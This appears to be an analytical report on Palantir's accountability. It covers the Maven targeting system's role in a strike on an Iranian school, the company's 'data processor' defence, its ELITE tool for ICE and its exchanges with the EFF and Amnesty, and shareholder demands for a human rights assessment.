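According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the American reporting, American analysts had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It also reports that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. This looks like the less obvious form of automation bias, in which people assume nothing is wrong because they get no warning.

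It is still unclear how far the AI was at fault. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis that blamed outdated data rather than a language model. Both can be true, since Maven could have recommended the site because of outdated data. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That would fit Palantir's account of how the system works, but it would also mean that the human check failed.

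Palantir's spokesperson said the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. This resembles its argument that customers control their data. The position has some merit, because Palantir didn't write the database entry, and software can't read a warning in a system it isn't connected to.

But the reply is hard to reconcile with the company's own standards. Palantir told the Lords to judge the whole system, and it told the Pentagon that any credible AI effort must deal with bad data. It also sells software for connecting scattered databases and tracing where information came from. Without the inquiry's full findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven lacked a check for stale intelligence or had one that the military didn't use.

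Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. It makes sense to use software to compare old records with new images, but this will also give tired reviewers another reason to assume that something else has already done the checking. Hudson (2026) points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the Pentagon still has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

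### Selling Maven as protection for civilians

By November 2026, Palantir was making civilian protection central to its pitch for military software. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) linked this to the challenge the company expects in a divided Washington. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress and were preparing to investigate its government contracts. Palantir also hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser. *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Tester called the arrangement "advisory in nature" and "not lobbying".

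The idea predates the new Congress, although the timing is convenient. In 2023 Palantir told the Lords that targeting software should give priority to information about possible civilian harm. The mechanism is also plausible. A program can check every target against a no-strike list without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and it can show a recent photograph of a playground to an officer who would otherwise have seen only a map reference.

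There is much less evidence that this has happened in practice. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reported that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. That doesn't show that the AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes it assisted is still secret. It's also weak evidence about Palantir, which joined the program later.

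Shabibi also describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who were killed, had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, and a human then made the wrong decision about the people in it.

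To support the new pitch, Palantir or the Pentagon would have to show that strikes planned with Maven harm fewer civilians than comparable strikes planned without it. They would also have to count the extra strikes that the software makes possible, because total deaths can rise even if each strike does less harm on average. Customers who buy Maven to protect civilians will reasonably expect it to warn them when an entry in a target database is ten years old, but Palantir's spokesperson said that this was not the company's job.

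## Palantir's claim that customers control the data and its use

Palantir's response to the Minab strike relied on an argument it had used for years about its civilian work. The core of it is the blog's 2020 "data processor" post, in which Palantir wrote that customers "define what can and cannot be done with their data", as quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Palantir supplied the rest in its letter to the EFF of 6 March 2026. Put together, the argument runs:

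1. Palantir handles data on its customers' instructions.
2. Each customer's system is separate from every other customer's.
3. When agencies share data, laws and written agreements govern the sharing.
4. The software logs what users do with the data.
5. So Palantir neither spies on people nor builds a master database about them.

The first two premises are decent evidence that no master database exists. They don't rule out surveillance, because a customer can still use its own data, in its own separate system, to watch people.

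Palantir's denials can also be narrower than they sound. In May 2025 the New York Times reported on the company's growing role in the Trump administration's efforts to merge federal data. Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue" and replied on X that it "never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans", according to Israel Hayom's *Palantir slams report, says it 'never collects data to unlawfully surveil Americans'*. That statement does not cover what Palantir's customers do with data they have already collected, or what they may do lawfully.

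### What a data processor answers for

In the same post, Palantir said that it was not a "data controller", which in data protection law is the party that decides why and how to use personal data. If a hospital hires a payroll firm, the hospital is the controller of its nurses' salary records and the firm is a processor. If someone misuses the records, the distinction helps a nurse work out who decided how to use them.

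Palantir's claim that customers control the data and its use doesn't settle who is morally responsible for harm. Suppose a company designs and installs a master-key system for a landlord and services it every week, while the landlord decides who carries the keys. If a caretaker uses one to search a tenant's flat, the company may have had no reason to expect it. But suppose tenants have complained about searches for months, and the company keeps servicing the locks and adds a screen showing who is at home. It is still following the landlord's instructions, but it knows about the searches, makes them easier and could stop helping. The company then shares the blame, though the landlord bears more of it.

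Palantir accepts part of this. It told the EFF that misuse is always a risk, and quoted its code of conduct, which states that technology "is not ethically neutral". Its human rights policy also refers to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing effort to find, prevent and answer for harms linked to their business. This duty goes beyond obeying national law, as the human rights group Amnesty International reminded Palantir in a 2025 exchange of letters, published as *Palantir* (2025).

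The NYU Stern researchers see a "direct contradiction" between this policy and the processor argument. A company can follow customers' instructions about data and still investigate how its product affects people, so the 2020 post alone doesn't create a contradiction. The conflict arises when Palantir cites following those instructions as a reason not to account for its product's effects on people.

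### The exchange with the EFF

In January 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a Palantir tool called ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. The EFF published its own report the same day. It had already warned that the government might consolidate its information, with Palantir's help, into "a single searchable, AI-driven interface", and it called the news the first evidence that this was happening.

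Palantir answered with the blog post "Correcting the Record". Palantir and the EFF spoke on 2 February, and the EFF also sent a letter of questions. The EFF asked what due diligence Palantir did before first working with ICE, how it reviews that work, and what it has done about reports of misuse. It also asked whether Palantir had used the means it had to prevent harm, including ending contracts.

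In its reply of 6 March, Palantir repeated that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is not a customer. The EFF accepted this in its published answer. Palantir had already corrected Amnesty on the same point in 2025, adding that its last contract with CBP ended in 2013. Palantir told the EFF that it might work with CBP in future.

Palantir also denied at length that it was building a master database. The EFF called this a "red herring" because it had never alleged one. Its concern was that ICE can search several databases through one Palantir screen, which may seem little different from a master database to the agent using it. The EFF is right about its own wording, but its January report also warned about "pooling" data and the "consolidation of government records", so Palantir's reading was understandable. Keeping the sources separate has some value, since a judge can order an agency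 to cut off one of them.

The EFF's stronger complaint is that Palantir left most of its questions unanswered. In the letter, Palantir describes a "layered approach" to assessing risk, but it mentions no review of its ICE work, no report of misuse and no change made as a result. Confidentiality may explain some of these gaps, but it's hard to see why it would stop Palantir from saying how often it reviews the contract and who does the reviewing.

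### What ELITE does

ELITE stands for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. An officer selects a person on a map and sees a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth, immigration number and address. The software also gives the address a confidence score out of 100, based on where the address came from and how recent it is. These details come from a leaked user guide described in *USA* (Cox, 2026), a set of extracts from the 404 Media report. Two examples in the guide score 98.95 and 77.25.

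The best evidence of how officers use the tool comes from an Oregon lawsuit, which Biometric Update covers in detail in *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. Palantir's description differs from the testimony and the guide on several points.

| Question | Palantir's letter | Testimony and leaked guide |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it show? | Known foreign nationals who meet the criteria for removal | People with an "immigration nexus", which could include naturalized citizens |
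| What is it for? | Finding the likely addresses of specific people | Also deciding where to carry out sweeps, according to testimony the EFF cites |
| How selective is it? | It supports "prioritized enforcement", for example against people with final removal orders | Users can turn off filters to show "all targets" in a special operations dataset |
| How good are the leads? | The data helps officers assess accurately whether someone can be removed | "Generally speaking", they were "not accurate" |

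Much of Palantir's account is compatible with the officers' accounts, because Palantir describes the tool's purpose and the officers describe how they used it. The same map can help an officer find one person and show where hundreds of others live.

On 27 February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai wrote that ICE officers had been "casting dragnets" over Oregon towns, and held that the plaintiffs would probably prove that officers had made unlawful warrantless arrests. The ruling is strong evidence about ICE's conduct but weaker evidence about how much ELITE contributed to it. In the raid at the center of the case, an officer called an apartment complex "target rich" because several vehicles there had owners with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers had checked license plates in a database, so it's unclear how much ELITE helped lead them to the building.

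The filter setting is harder for Palantir to explain as a customer's misuse of the tool, because the option to turn off the filters is part of the design. The setting alone doesn't prove mass targeting, because a special operations dataset might be small. When Palantir wrote to the EFF a week after the Oregon ruling, it addressed neither the testimony nor the setting.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, describes ELITE even more modestly than Palantir does. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), DHS presents it as a source of "normalized address data" that shouldn't be the main basis for legally significant decisions. DHS therefore doesn't class the tool as "high impact" AI, which would require extra risk management. But Palantir told the EFF that the data helps officers assess whether they can remove someone, which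 is a legally significant question. If Palantir is right, DHS's classification looks too low.

### Medicaid, voter and protester records

Later in 2026, court filings and government documents revealed more about how Palantir handled ICE's data. The first case involved Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. A federal judge had allowed health officials to give ICE certain details about immigrants without legal status. In January, the officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally, and ICE passed the data to Palantir, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

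Palantir said that its customers control their own data and that it had purged the file "pursuant to government instruction". This is how a processor should behave, and it supports the first premise. The case counts against the third premise, because the agencies shared too much despite a data-sharing agreement and a court order. Officials said ICE had sent the data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat, a transfer that a log of activity inside Palantir's platform wouldn't record. ICE later found that half a dozen of its users still had copies of the file.

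The second case involved voter data. In *ICE shared voter data with Peter Thiel’s Palantir, new documents show*, Knutson (2026) revealed an internal report from July in which ICE's investigators wrote that data from six states was "pending Palantir entry into" ELITE. Voter rolls are an odd source for ELITE, a tool meant to locate foreign nationals, because they contain very few noncitizens. Palantir has said that it hosts ELITE but does not control or retain the data. Knutson thinks the documents suggest otherwise. I don't think they refute the claim about control, since processors often enter data when a customer tells them to. They do suggest that Palantir does more than deliver software for the customer to run, though they don't establish whether it ever entered the data.

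The third case concerns people who watch and film ICE at work. In March, Palantir told the EFF that it had no part in any database of protesters and knew of no such effort. In June, federal officials acknowledged collecting information on some protesters but denied keeping a database tracking US citizens (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*).

In October, four observers in Maine gave a fuller account in their *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). They allege that an agent warned one of them, Carlyn Williams, that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist, then classified her in an investigative database. According to the motion, border officers later detained her and her spouse because of that record. The plaintiffs want the court to order changes to her records in two systems, including Investigative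 Case Management (ICM), the case software Palantir has long supplied to ICE.

If the allegations are true, agents could use an ordinary case file and didn't need a special protester database. Palantir's denial could therefore be literally correct and still give observers little protection. The motion doesn't show that Palantir knew about the records in March. But the company now has reason to ask ICE about them, and under the UN principles, new evidence of this kind is grounds for another review.

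### The duty to engage

Palantir also defends keeping customers whose work endangers human rights. It told the EFF that protecting those rights "requires engagement", including with institutions whose tasks are in tension with some of them. The argument has some force, because an immigration agency won't close if a supplier leaves, and it may make fewer mistakes with better records.

But Palantir has not always followed this principle. In 2020 it told Amnesty that it had "purposefully declined" contracts with CBP and with Enforcement and Removal Operations, the ICE branch that detains and deports people, partly because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". At the time, Palantir worked only with ICE's investigations branch, and it pointed to that separation when answering critics. By July 2025 it had acknowledged that its expanded work directly served the deportation branch.

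Palantir then told Amnesty that contractors shouldn't set government policy and that it was "not an oversight authority". This fits its view that elected governments should decide how to use its technology. But its 2020 refusal to help with part of immigration enforcement hadn't set policy, because the government remained free to enforce the law.

Palantir explained the change to its staff on an internal wiki page, which 404 Media published in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*. It cited growing public support for immigration enforcement and its own development into "a more mature partner for ICE". Neither reason implies that the risks had fallen. Palantir warned on the same page that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that it cannot address many of the risks.

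A fair test of engagement is whether it brought the improvements Palantir hoped for on the same page: better data, better coordination between agencies, and up-to-date privacy documents. The Oregon testimony suggests problems with the data, though it comes from one operation. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reported in September that the government had never published a legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, and that new deportation officers could use the app before clearing background checks. Palantir can't publish the government's assessment or vet the government's recruits, but it said its involvement would support safeguards of this sort.

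Palantir could reply that ICE would have done worse without it. For example, an officer might look someone up in ELITE, see that a court has blocked the person's removal, and call off the arrest. A count of such cases would support this argument, as would a fall in wrongful arrests after ICE adopted ELITE. Amnesty asked for similar evidence in August 2025, when it urged Palantir to show that staying involved had led to "rights-compliant outcomes". A rise in wrongful arrests, or repeated warnings from Palantir that ICE ignored, would count against staying involved.

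Palantir also needs a threshold for ending a contract, because without one it can treat every abuse as another reason to stay. Some employees have discussed ending the contract if ICE's use of the software becomes extrajudicial or violates the company's civil liberties principles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Palantir declined to comment on those discussions, and its letter to the EFF doesn't give a threshold.

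Palantir probably has some bargaining power. ICE replaced one of Palantir's earlier tools in 2022 with one built in-house, then came back to Palantir. According to the wiki page, the in-house tool attracted only a small fraction of the old tool's nearly 3,700 users. AFSC's *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that DHS gave Palantir a purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion in February 2026. An agency that relies on Palantir this much has reason to listen to it, but Palantir also has more to lose by threatening to leave.

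### Calls for an outside assessment

In July 2025 Amnesty asked Palantir to stop its immigration enforcement work and publish the full findings of its human rights due diligence. Palantir replied that it had "always worked to be as transparent as possible" and pointed to its published articles, but provided no assessment of the ICE contract. It did persuade Amnesty to drop a claim that ImmigrationOS, another system it was building for ICE, could gather intelligence from public sources such as social media. Critics without access do get technical details wrong, which is a good reason to give an independent assessor access.

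Levine, the New York City comptroller, requested such an assessment in February 2026. He oversees pension funds that own Palantir shares. He noted that independent directors usually learn about risks from management, and that Airbnb and Uber had commissioned outside reviews. Audacy reported that Palantir did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Shareholders then voted on a proposal from the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, asking Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment. The board recommended voting against it, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). It won 12.47% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, but the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace (2026) put support among shareholders outside the company at 56%. If both figures are right and no insiders voted in favor,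 outside shareholders cast only about 22% of the votes, so the proposal would have fallen far short of a majority even with their unanimous support.
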